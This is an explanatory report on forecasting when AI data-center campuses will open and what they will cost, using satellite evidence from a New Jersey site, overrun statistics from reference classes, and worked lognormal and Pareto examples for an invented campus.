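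Images have to be frequent as well as sharp. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days and show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which may be months apart. If chillers are absent in one image and present in the next, a forecaster should record the installation date as the range between the two image dates.

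Even coarse images can show that an announcement was too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists compared the developer Khazna's statements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had originally promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and its April statement gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

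Commissioning is the hardest stage to see in ordinary photographs. Thermal cameras, which SynMax flies over sites on drones, help because cooling units warm up when the building's chips are working. But on a single flight, a building that is idle that day will look the same as one that has never run.

### The New Jersey site

DataOne, a French developer, is building the campus in Vineland, New Jersey, for Nebius, which will use it to serve Microsoft. On 5 March 2025 Nebius announced a phased site of up to 300 MW and said the first capacity could be ready that summer. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, which implied July. But Knuhtsen and colleagues collected different targets from the chief executive's public posts: 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The first 50 MW was therefore due in either four months or six, depending on which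 target is used.

In June DataOne acknowledged a delay to August. In September an executive described the 50 MW building as almost ready, while satellite images showed crews installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the first 25 MW was ready around October. Their image from 15 December shows the second set of chillers still being installed, so they put completion of the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. The slippage falls to between 67% and 83% if the original plan is taken as six months instead of four.

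Ten or eleven months is also fast compared with other sources' figures. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as typical, but it counts from the first concept. Vineland's council had already approved the project by early 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* (2026). S&P Global's estimate of 12 to 14 months is a fairer comparison because it covers construction alone, and DataOne was faster than that too.

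It did so only if work began in early 2025. SynMax dates the land clearing to 22 February 2025 and the start of construction to 12 March. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) dates the clearing to 31 May 2024, almost nine months earlier. Counting from then, the first 50 MW took nineteen or twenty months, which is unremarkable, and the slippage against a promised date of July 2025 falls to about 50%. Hayes also puts the start of construction in early 2025, so SynMax's dates seem better for the building.

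The finishing date is less certain. Knuhtsen and colleagues inferred it from the chillers, but SynMax's drone found the chillers cold on 9 March 2026. They were also cold on 3 June, when SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) called the lack of heat a definitive finding. On 25 June, parts of the cooling system were warm and about 25 of the site's 62 generators were running. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) described this as the first clear sign that the building was operating, at partial load.

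Nebius gives a different account. According to Cleanview, the company reported delivering the first of nine parts of Microsoft's order in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, and told the *Financial Times* that both were on time. Some evidence supports an earlier start. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* cites maintenance logs suggesting that the first generators ran in October 2025, and neighbors had complained of noise since November. But Hayes reports that New Jersey's environmental regulator found no generators on the site when it inspected in December, and Cleanview puts the planned grid supply at only about 5 MW. If both are right, the building can't have been running anywhere near 25 MW that month, let alone 50.

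The accounts may be compatible. Nebius signed the Microsoft contract in September 2025, after DataOne had already missed its July target, so the agreed dates probably allowed for the delay. Chips can also be available to a customer without running hard enough to show up on a thermal camera, and the contract allows Nebius to supply capacity from elsewhere. The cold thermal readings are better evidence about whether the chips were busy than a company's statement that it met its contract. SynMax's photographs also deserve more trust than its modeling, whose estimate of the earliest possible opening changed from 24 December 2025 in March to 4 July 2025 in June.

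| Promise | Event taken as the finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW in four months (March 2025) | Cooling complete, January or February 2026 | Six or seven months late |
| 50 MW by September (March 2025) | Cooling complete, January or February 2026 | Four or five months late |
| 50 MW in four months (March 2025) | First clear heat from the cooling units, 25 June 2026 | Almost twelve months late |
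| 100 MW by the end of 2025 (March 2025) | Still 50 MW in July 2026 | More than six months late |
| Contract with Microsoft (September 2025) | Deliveries in November 2025 and February 2026, as reported by Nebius | On time so far |
| All 300 MW by November 2026 (January 2026) | Still 50 MW in July 2026 | Almost certainly late |

DataOne was roughly nine to twelve months late with its first 50 MW if finishing means that the chips are in use. For a lender checking whether the developer had installed the equipment, it was four to seven months late. Microsoft may have no complaint, but MarketBeat reports that more than half of Microsoft's order was due in the second half of 2026, so the early deliveries show only whether part of the contract was met on time.

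### Common misreadings

People often mistake a finished building for a working data center. In March 2026, Vineland's first building looked complete, with its cooling units installed but cold, and its second was far from complete. IIR Energy, a supplier of industry data, listed both as operational, the second since 27 February. On 3 June, SynMax photographed the second building with gaps in its roof and no cooling equipment. Cleanview also lists 100 MW as operating at the site from 2025, although its longer profile describes the on-site power supply as not yet running. Anyone using such a database to measure delays would record the second building as finished months before it could have opened.

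A first phase can also be mistaken for the whole campus. Blackridge Research's *Massive AI Data Center Nearing Completion In South Jersey* (2025) described a 2.6-million-square-foot facility as nearly complete in July 2025. The phase Cleanview lists as built covers 130,000 square feet, 5% of that. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* reports that the city approved the site plan for the second phase only in 2026. A reader who trusted the 2025 description would later conclude that a nearly finished campus had stalled, when most of it had not been started.

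The reverse mistake is to assign the full campus's capacity to the first phase's date. Cloudburst promised 50 MW for 2026 out of an eventual 1.2 GW, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that had all 1.2 GW opening that year. When the first phase slips into 2027, a tracker with that entry will show 1,200 MW of delayed capacity instead of 50, which is 24 times too much.

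## Choosing comparable projects

After deciding what counts as late, a forecaster looks for finished projects similar enough to the campus to predict how it will turn out. Forecasters call this set a reference class, and the choice of class greatly changes the forecast. Epoch AI puts the price of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion. A campus budgeted at that price would end up costing a little over $38 billion if it had the average overrun of a solar farm, $57 billion if it had the average overrun of a large building, and $79 billion if it had the average overrun of an IT project.

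A builder's claim that nothing like an AI campus has existed before is a reason to expect a larger overrun, whether or not the claim is true. Flyvbjerg calls this belief uniqueness bias, and thinks it leads planners to ignore relevant evidence from other projects. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) found that IT projects were three times as likely to go far over budget if the people involved described them as unique. Some of those projects probably were unusual, and risky for that reason.

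### Overruns by type of project

The best-known list of overruns, in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, covers 25 types of project. According to extracts in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner exclude inflation and measure overruns from the final decision to invest. Including inflation and using an earlier baseline could make some overruns several times larger.

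The table combines the book's figures for nuclear power and IT with another set from Flyvbjerg's database that covers all the project types most relevant to a campus. "Tail" refers to projects that went over budget by 50% or more.

| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Share of projects in the tail | Mean overrun in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 117% | 53% | 205% |
| Nuclear power (2023 book) | 120% | 55% | 204% |
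| IT | 107% | 21% | 519% |
| IT (2023 book) | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 51% | 25% | 158% |
| Fossil power plants | 13% | 14% | 79% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Wind power | 8% | 0% | none |
| Solar power | 1% | 3% | 50% |

The book's mean cost overruns for other project types are close to these. Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* gives them as 13% for wind and 1% for solar. The book's mean for buildings is 62%, which strategy+business presented as the mean for the whole database. Firmsconsulting's *If you think a 20% buffer is enough for your IT project* gives it as the mean for major building projects. The estimate that overrunning projects must average at least 124% assumed that 62% was the mean for the whole database, so it doesn't hold for large projects in general.

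The buildings category is broad, though it looks like the natural match for a data center. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's examples of building overruns include the Sydney Opera House, which cost 1,400% more than its estimate, but a data hall has more in common with a warehouse.

The energy figures matter because many campuses will have their own power plants. An independent study of 662 energy projects of ten types, by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues at Boston University, broadly supports the figures' ranking of project types. Nuclear plants went over budget by 102.5% on average, according to the University of Chicago's *A new study from the Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability finds* (2025), while solar and transmission projects did well. But Sovacool's team found significant average overruns in cost and time at gas-fired plants, so the 13% for fossil plants may be too low for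 a campus that depends on gas turbines. The study included plants of just over one megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025), so many of the projects may have been far smaller than a campus's power supply.

All these figures are for cost, and the same type of project can have a different record on delays. Nuclear plants, for example, take 65% longer than planned on average, compared with a cost overrun of 120%.

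### Why IT is the warning case

In the book's figures, 18% of IT projects go over budget by 50% or more, a smaller share than for buildings, but their average overrun is 447%. They contribute 0.18 × 447 = 80 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects, which is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in about 9% under budget on average. A manager could run several IT projects without trouble and wrongly conclude that the risk was small.

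The mean cost overrun for IT projects is itself unstable. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, put it at 27% for 1,471 projects. The later figures are 73% and 107%, while the two means for nuclear power are only three points apart. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) gives an example of what moves the IT mean, a small job to customize workflow software that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That one job accounts for six percentage points of the 80% mean overrun in a sample of 4,677 projects.

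Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT with 22 other types of project. They fitted theoretical distributions to the overruns of each type and tested the median and the tail separately. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, reports that the data covered 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, and that researchers divided each project's actual cost by its estimate at the final investment decision. IT had the fattest tail, even though only 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants and every Olympic Games.

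The team ranked the tails by a number called α. In a tail of this kind, the chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds some high value x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a lower α means more extreme outcomes. With α = 2, a quarter of the projects that exceed any high ratio also exceed twice that ratio, compared with 53% at IT's α of 0.92. A distribution with an α of 1 or less has no finite mean, and IT was the only project type in that range. Any real sample still has an average, but it tends to rise as researchers add projects, because eventually a new extreme overrun outweighs all the earlier ones.

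That result is not settled. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* gives an α of 2.3 for a similar number of IT projects, but its formula defines the exponent differently, so the equivalent value is 1.3, which allows a finite mean. The estimated α fell below the critical level only when the researchers restricted the tail to projects that cost at least seven times their estimates. The samples for other project types are also much smaller, averaging about 257 projects each, because IT makes up almost half of the 11,011. A sample of 257 will usually miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand projects, so some of these types may have fatter tails than they appear to.

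### Is a chip cluster an IT project?

In these studies, "IT" mostly means business software. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* has categories for resource planning, supply chain, human resources and management information systems. It puts another 1,706 projects under "other" and has no category for data centers. The median project had an estimated cost of $700,000 and the largest $594 million. The researchers found similar tails in the cost overruns of small, medium and large projects, but even their largest project is far smaller than a gigawatt campus. A $1,500 job can cost 280 times its budget, but the owner of a $38 billion campus would run out of money before an overrun that large.

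Budzier and Flyvbjerg's study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which had an average initial budget of $130 million, offers a closer comparison. Of these projects, 26% of those for standard software, 18% of those for custom software and 14% of those for IT infrastructure went over budget by more than 25%. Channel Insider's *Out-of-Control IT Projects Can Kill Enterprises* (2011) also reports that the Oxford researchers found a low risk of overruns in hardware infrastructure and a high risk in software. A chip cluster belongs in the infrastructure category, but a 14% risk of such an overrun is still substantial.

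A cluster shares one probable cause of extreme overruns with IT projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* attributes these overruns to dependence between components, which lets a problem in one part spread to others. The chips in a cluster also depend on one another, because they have to work as a single machine. Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss causes such as unclear goals and the difficulty of seeing progress on something intangible, but neither applies well to rows of racks. The tail of the IT distribution is therefore useful for asking how far a cluster could go over budget, but the IT mean is a poor estimate of the expected overrun for the whole campus.

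Delays are less extreme than cost overruns, even in IT. Among the 962 projects with schedule data, α is 2.3 for delays, against a comparable 1.3 for cost. On those figures, about 12% of IT projects that cost at least twice their estimate will cost at least ten times their estimate, but only 2.5% of those that take at least twice as long as planned will take at least ten times as long. An average delay is therefore meaningful even where an average cost overrun may not be. In the public-sector sample, the typical project took 24% longer than planned, and the median delay among projects with the worst cost overruns was 41%.

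### What the Federal Reserve found about data centers

The best public evidence on data centers themselves comes from a US Federal Reserve Board paper, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). It uses records that the construction data company Dodge collected between 2003 and September 2025. The paper uses abandonment rates and building times to forecast national investment, and both are also useful for forecasting a single campus.

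Brandsaas and colleagues treated a plan as abandoned if construction had not started after 48 months, because about 95% of the projects that ever start do so within that time. By this measure, developers abandoned 33% of the 1,711 plans in the sample and 30% of the 169 plans worth more than $250 million, so size made little difference. The rate varied from about 20% to 45% between years.

The abandonment rate applies to planned projects, and the team found that developers abandon few projects once construction has begun. SynMax likewise recorded only one cancellation among the sites it had seen cleared. A forecaster should therefore give both an opening date for a newly announced campus and a probability that it never gets built. Forecasters can't estimate that probability from slippage figures, because a project that never finishes has no final duration.

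Plans above $250 million took an average of 15 months to reach the start of construction and another 20 months to reach completion. The median wait before construction was only 9 months, but a tenth of projects waited 37 months or more. Construction took a median of 18 months, and at least 35 months for the slowest tenth.

Brandsaas and colleagues also used a regression, a line fitted through the data, to relate construction time to a project's value:

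Months from start to completion = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(value in billions of dollars)

The formula in the paper uses "log", but only the natural logarithm (ln) fits the paper's data. The median project was worth about $10 million and took 9 months, and with ln, the formula gives 9.2 months. For a $1 billion project, the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives about 19 months. For a $10 billion project, it gives 19.15 + 2.15 × 2.30 = 24.1 months. Each doubling of value adds only a month and a half.

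Many builders of giant campuses also promise two years, but the formula is weak support for their schedules because it is based on very little data from large projects. Only 48 completed projects worth more than $250 million have a recorded construction time, and nine in ten of the large plans were worth less than about $1.1 billion. A $10 billion campus is far outside that range. Giant sites could take longer than the formula predicts, for example because they need new power plants, and the data would not show it.

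The average for large projects may also be too low. Dodge recorded a construction start for 113 of them but a duration for only 48, and many of the others were probably still unfinished in September 2025. Among recent starts, only the fast projects could have finished by then. Brandsaas and colleagues also left out Dodge's master reports, which group several buildings or phases under one project, so for an eight-building campus, their figures may be closer to the time needed for one building than for all eight.

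The main limitation is that these figures are durations, so they don't measure how late any project was. The formula is most useful for spotting unrealistic promises. For example, a developer that promises to complete a $10 billion campus in 12 months is allowing half the time the formula gives.

### Figures from companies that sell forecasts

Two companies publish figures on how late data centers are, and both sell tools for predicting or preventing delays. Ansar told Fierce Network that nine in ten data centers are late, by 34% on average, citing figures from his company, Foresight. If the 34% covers only late projects, the average for all projects is about 31%, assuming none finish early.

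nPlan, which trains its forecasting software on 750,000 past schedules from construction and other projects, says that 60% of data center projects slip by more than three months. On a two-year schedule, that means a slippage of more than 12.5%. It also says that 88% are delayed before crews have laid the foundations. If so, much of the delay comes early, and a forecaster who measures from the start of construction should expect less slippage than one who measures from an earlier plan. nPlan does not explain in its summary how many of the 750,000 schedules are for data centers or which baseline it uses.

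Both companies benefit if customers believe that delays are common. Their data may also be unrepresentative, since the investors who work with Foresight might be more willing to share records of projects that worried them. But the companies have the original schedules, which outsiders lack.

No independent body appears to publish planned and actual dates for a large sample of data centers, and the Federal Reserve's figures allow only a rough check of Foresight's 34% slippage. If large projects took an average of 20 months and slipped by 34%, their builders had planned on about 15 months (20 ÷ 1.34). If they slipped by 10%, the plan was about 18 months. Both plans are believable, given that Axios puts construction at 12 to 18 months. Foresight's figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and forecasters should be ready to revise it as the first gigawatt campuses finish.

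### One class or several

The simplest approach is to treat a campus as one megaproject and use the record of all large projects. That provides thousands of cases, including disasters too rare to show up reliably in a small sample. However, an average across reactors and solar farms describes neither, and it depends heavily on which projects researchers happened to collect.

Comparing an AI campus only with other data centers gives a much better match. They have the same kinds of contractors, equipment and customers, and their delays already reflect the usual problems with power and cooling. But few of the finished ones are large. Brandsaas and colleagues found that data centers planned between 2019 and 2022 had an average value of $114 million, compared with almost $2 billion for those planned in the first nine months of 2025.

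A forecaster can also split the campus into parts and find a class for each.

| Part of the campus | Closest record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Data centers above $250 million, which took an average of 20 months to build | Only 48 completed projects, mostly far smaller than a gigawatt campus |
| On-site gas plant | Fossil power plants, with a mean cost overrun of 13% | Sovacool's team found significant overruns at gas plants |
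| Grid connection | Transmission lines, with a mean cost overrun of 8% | Leaves out the wait for a utility to approve the connection |
| Chips and network | Public-sector IT infrastructure, where 14% of projects went over budget by more than 25% | Older government projects, with nothing like a modern AI cluster |

Using a separate reference class for each part of a campus works better for costs, which can be added up, than for schedules. A late gas plant may hold up everything else, or it may not matter if the grid connection is ready. Separate classes also miss problems that arise between the parts, such as having to change the cooling system because the owner has chosen different chips. Dividing the project more finely brings the forecast closer to the inside view, in which the forecaster works from the builder's own list of tasks.

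Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between similarity and sample size. The British National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* separates the first reactors of a design from later copies, which is sensible because first attempts should be harder. But its schedule forecast for first-of-a-kind reactors is based on only five projects. Five projects drawn at random have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of including none from the worst fifth of outcomes. Even the 48 large data centers provide little evidence about extremes, because the figure of 35 months for the slowest tenth depends on about five of them.

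Statistical tests can help decide when to widen a class. Researchers forecasting the cost of nuclear waste stores had only 22 finished ones, so they compared them with 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines. The stores and power plants had similar cost risks, so the researchers combined them into a class of 216. They left the mines out of the cost forecast because mines had a lower cost risk, though a similar schedule risk. With only 22 projects, a test can easily miss a real difference, but testing is still better than choosing a class because it sounds right. Companies with private schedule data could use the same method to compare large and small data centers.

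The record of data centers is the most sensible starting point for predicting when an AI campus will open, with a separate estimate for the power supply if the site needs its own plant or a new grid connection. The chips should have their own reference class in the cost forecast, because otherwise an average based on buildings would determine the predicted overrun for about 70% of the budget. The wider megaproject record is most useful for judging how bad the worst outcomes could be, since a sample of 48 data centers is too small to show this.

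## Calculating a forecast from past projects

Once a forecaster has chosen a reference class, calculating a date or a budget takes little more than arithmetic. Reference class forecasting adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the builder's own estimate. The size of the uplift depends on how much the earlier projects in the class overran and how much risk of an overrun the person paying will accept.

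### From past outcomes to an uplift

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected the cost overruns of 172 finished road projects for the UK Department for Transport. They arranged the overruns as a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of projects at or below each level of overrun. In 40% of the projects the overrun was 10% or less, and in 80% it was 32% or less. The department usually accepted a 20% risk of going over budget on large local schemes, so it needed an uplift of 32%, the overrun that only a fifth of the projects had exceeded. A £100 million estimate would therefore become a budget of £132 million.

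An investor willing to accept a 50% risk of a cost overrun on a road would need to add 15% to the estimated cost, while one who accepted a 10% risk would need to add 45%. For railways, the uplift is 40% for a 50% risk, 57% for a 20% risk and 68% for a 10% risk. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) calculates that a £4 billion railway would need an extra £1.6 billion for a 50% risk and £2.7 billion for a 10% risk.

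This method doesn't require the forecaster to predict what will go wrong. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979, and thought that neglecting the distribution of past outcomes was perhaps the main source of error in forecasting. As Flyvbjerg summarises it, the forecaster moves the best guess toward the class average and widens the range of likely outcomes toward that of the class.

Later versions of the method differ in how much judgment they allow. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts from the assumption that a project will do no better or worse than earlier ones, then permits adjustments. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* has the decision maker predict where in the distribution the project will fall. That could let optimism back in, because most builders will place themselves in the better half. Flyvbjerg's rule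 is safer because it lets managers use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* says 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to start. That may be enough to estimate a median, but with 25 projects the 80th percentile depends on the five worst.

### Use by governments

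In 2003, the UK Treasury told officials to use data from past projects to correct their estimates for optimism. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted money for transport schemes had to apply these corrections, called uplifts.

The first recorded use came that October, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan for Edinburgh's second tram line. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base and calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. By this estimate, the promoter's total had less than a 50% chance of being enough. Arup thought its figures were probably low too, because the uplifts are meant for projects at the final business case stage and the tram had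 not reached the outline stage.

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the users of reference class forecasting. Governments sometimes have to use a reference class of projects from other countries. TII, Ireland's national roads body, admits in its *RCF guidelines for national road projects* that much of the international experience it cites does not truly reflect its own. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, but according to Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), it has not become common in the United States.

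### When an invented campus will open

Suppose a developer starts building a one-gigawatt campus on 1 January 2027 and plans to finish in 18 months, on 1 July 2028. Assume that the average slippage for such projects is 34%, the figure Ansar gave for data centers, and that it is measured from the start of construction. The expected duration is 18 × 1.34 = 24.1 months, so the campus would be expected to open in early January 2029.

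To say how likely that date is, the forecaster needs the full distribution of the ratio of actual to planned duration, which nobody appears to have published for data centers. It is reasonable to assume that the ratio is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a longer tail on the late side than on the early side. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* cites a study by Little, who found that a lognormal distribution described the schedules of 106 software projects at one company.

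A lognormal distribution has two parameters: μ, the mean of the logarithm, and σ, its standard deviation. Ansar's claim that nine in ten data centers are late supplies the second fact needed to find both:

μ = 1.28σ (so that 90% of projects are late)

μ + σ²/2 = ln(1.34) = 0.293 (so that the average ratio is 1.34)

The solution is σ = 0.211 and μ = 0.270. The median ratio is e^0.270 = 1.31, which gives 23.6 months and an even chance of opening by late December 2028. For the 80% date, the forecaster adds 0.84σ to μ before taking the exponential, which gives a ratio of about 1.56, or 28 months, and a date in early May 2029. The 90% date is late July 2029, more than a year after the developer's date.

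These dates depend on the assumptions. If average slippage were 17% instead of 34%, the expected opening would be three months earlier, in early October 2028. The distribution is also somewhat more pessimistic than nPlan's data. It implies that 71% of 18-month projects slip by more than three months, while nPlan reports 60% for data centers of all durations. The calculation also treats the campus as a single project and doesn't model whether power, permits and equipment all arrive in time.

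The right date depends on who is asking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the median for someone who accepts even odds, and usually the 80% value for a client with one or a few very large projects. The most cautious client they had worked with by 2018 chose 95%. For an investor with many projects, they recommend the mean, because overruns on some projects offset savings on others. Flyvbjerg had earlier suggested the median for such investors, but using it can be a costly mistake. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, the median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate.

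### What the invented campus will cost

The forecaster can apply a separate cost uplift to each part of the campus. The budget below uses Epoch AI's price of $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power and adds $2 billion for a gas plant. The split between buildings and grid connection is invented, and each part's ratio of actual to budgeted cost is assumed to be lognormal.

| Part | Budget | Average overrun | Uplift for 80% certainty | Basis |
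|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | $26 billion | 10% | 21% | Average assumed; spread set so that 14% of projects go more than 25% over, as in public-sector IT infrastructure |
| Buildings, cooling and site works | $11 billion | 25% | 40% | Both figures assumed, well below the 51% average for buildings of all kinds |
| Gas plant | $2 billion | 13% | 39% | Fossil power plants, where 14% go at least 50% over |
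| Grid connection | $1 billion | 8% | 25% | Transmission lines, where 4% go at least 50% over |

The expected total cost is the sum of the parts' average costs, even if the parts affect one another. That sum is 28.6 + 13.75 + 2.26 + 1.08 = $45.7 billion, or 14% over the $40 billion budget.

The 80% budget does depend on how the costs of the parts are related. If they are independent, a bad result for the buildings will often coincide with a decent one for the chips. The standard deviations of the four costs are about $3.6 billion, $2.0 billion, $0.7 billion and $0.2 billion. If the costs are independent, the forecaster can take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a standard deviation of $4.2 billion for the whole campus. A lognormal total with that standard deviation and a mean of $45.7 billion has an 80th percentile of about $49.2 billion, 23% over budget.

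If the parts' costs always rise and fall together, they all reach their 80% values at once, so the forecaster can add those values. The total is 31.5 + 15.4 + 2.8 + 1.3 = $51.0 billion, 27% over budget.

The two answers are less than $2 billion apart because chips make up about two-thirds of the budget, so the other parts can't offset much of a chip overrun. The gap widens to about $4 billion for someone who wants 95% certainty of staying within budget. That requires about $53 billion if the parts' costs are independent and $57 billion if they move together.

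Real campuses probably fall between these extremes. A tariff, a shortage of electricians or a change of chips could raise several costs at once. An owner with no reserve elsewhere should use the higher total. Even if the parts' costs turn out to be independent, $51 billion has about an 11% chance of being too little.

### Why averages fail when tails are fat

A lognormal distribution may make disasters look too rare. The usual model for a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define by an equation equivalent to this one:

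P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

This is the survival function, the probability that an outcome X, such as the ratio of actual to estimated cost, exceeds some value x. θ is the lowest value the distribution covers, and α is the tail exponent. If α is greater than 1, the mean is αθ/(α − 1), which is 2θ when α = 2 and 11θ when α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

The St. Petersburg paradox shows how a mean can be infinite. A player tosses a coin until it comes up tails and receives $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payout. The length has no limit, so the expected payout is infinite, though Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play. A Pareto tail with α = 1 works the same way. Overruns at least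 twice as large are half as common, so each doubling adds the same amount to the average.

Real costs can't be infinite, but capping the distribution makes the average depend on the cap. With α = 1 and θ = 1, capping the cost at 10 times the estimate gives a mean of 3.3, and capping it at 100 times gives 5.6. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead, and defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They list losses from nuclear accidents and cyber attacks among those with exponents below 1, the range where Flyvbjerg and colleagues placed IT cost overruns.

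Even a finite mean can be very hard to measure. Suppose cost ratios followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.3, the earlier estimate for IT. About 85% of projects would then fall below the mean, and if all projects had equal budgets, the worst 1% would account for 35% of total spending. Construction times are known for 48 large data centers. A random sample of that size has a 62% chance (0.99^48) of including none of the worst 1%, so its average will usually be too low.

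*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a more extreme example from wars with more than 10,000 victims, where the estimated true mean was three to four times the observed average. It recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from that, because estimates of α are more stable. Chen and Wang recommend methods that rely on the ranking of outcomes. Medians and 80% values also rely on ranking, so they stay the same whether the worst project went over budget by 100% or by 10,000%, which is a good reason to quote them instead of an average.

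For the invented campus, the choice of tail mainly affects the worst cases. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, statistical tests rejected a lognormal tail for IT costs (p = 0.02 and 0.03) but not a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. Under the lognormal schedule above, the campus has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of taking more than three times as long as planned. The chance rises to about 1 in 110 if durations beyond twice the planned time follow a Pareto tail with the exponent of 2.3 found for IT schedules. This difference matters to a lender who would be ruined by a three-year delay. A tenant choosing a moving date can ignore it, because the median and 80% dates don't change.

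### A project that is already late

Suppose the campus is still not open on 1 July 2029, a year after it was due. Builders in this position often say they need only a few more months. A forecaster who knows only how late the campus is can calculate how much more delay to expect, and the result depends heavily on the tail of the distribution of delays.

Under an exponential distribution, the expected further delay is always the same, however late the project already is. If delays average 6 months, a project that is 12 months late can expect 6 more, for a total of 18. Under a Pareto distribution, the expected further delay grows in proportion to the delay so far:

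Expected total delay = delay so far × α/(α − 1)

With α = 2, a project that is 12 months late has an expected total delay of 12 × 2/1 = 24 months. Chen and Wang describe the general property that the mean excess over a threshold rises linearly with the threshold. The table also includes the lognormal distribution used earlier for the campus.

| Assumed distribution | Expected total delay | Expected opening | Chance of a total delay over 36 months |
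|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, as in the campus forecast | 15.5 months | Mid-October 2029 | 0.03% |
| Exponential, 6-month mean | 18 months | January 2030 | 1.8% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 24 months | July 2030 | 11% |

Much of the gap between the last two figures comes from rare, very long delays. For a campus that is already a year late, the median total delay is 16.2 months under the exponential distribution and 17.0 months under the Pareto. Even with the Pareto's fat tail, the campus has about an even chance of opening within five more months.

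The exponent of 2 is an assumption. The 2.3 estimated for IT schedules can't replace it in this formula because it describes total duration compared with the plan, not the delay alone. The rule also leaves out everything a forecaster might know about the site. Chillers on every roof and a live grid connection are better evidence than any formula. The rule is most useful when the only new information is another revised date from the builder.

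### How accurate the forecasts have been

Park carried out the largest of these tests, on transport projects costing more than $100 million. A review of 50 large British public projects from before the reform had found an average cost overrun of 38%. The average was 5% for 39 transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the earlier group included many kinds of project. Some of the improvement is also automatic, since adding an uplift to a budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same.

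Park's comparison with the United States is more convincing. American planners set budgets for 68 transport projects using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model of the project many times with random inputs. They aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget, and 53% of the projects did. British planners aimed for 50% and achieved 62%, or 24 projects out of 39. If each British project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, at least 24 would do so about one time in ten, so the British budgets were roughly right and the American ones were too low. Park left out cancelled projects and cost increases from before the design was complete, so both countries' success rates are probably overstated.

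Individual forecasts could still be far out. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

The results from Australia are mixed. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, studied a state roads authority that combined reference class forecasting with the traditional fixed percentage by setting its reserves within ranges taken from past performance. Its 36 projects cost 9.7% less than forecast on average. The traditional method came closer, with costs averaging 3.9% above the estimates in a survey of 38 conventional projects. A third group of 11 water projects did best, with costs 3.5% below forecast and the least variation. Their estimators gave each component its own distribution and added them up, as in the campus example. The evidence for this method is encouraging but weak, since one team made all 11 estimates.

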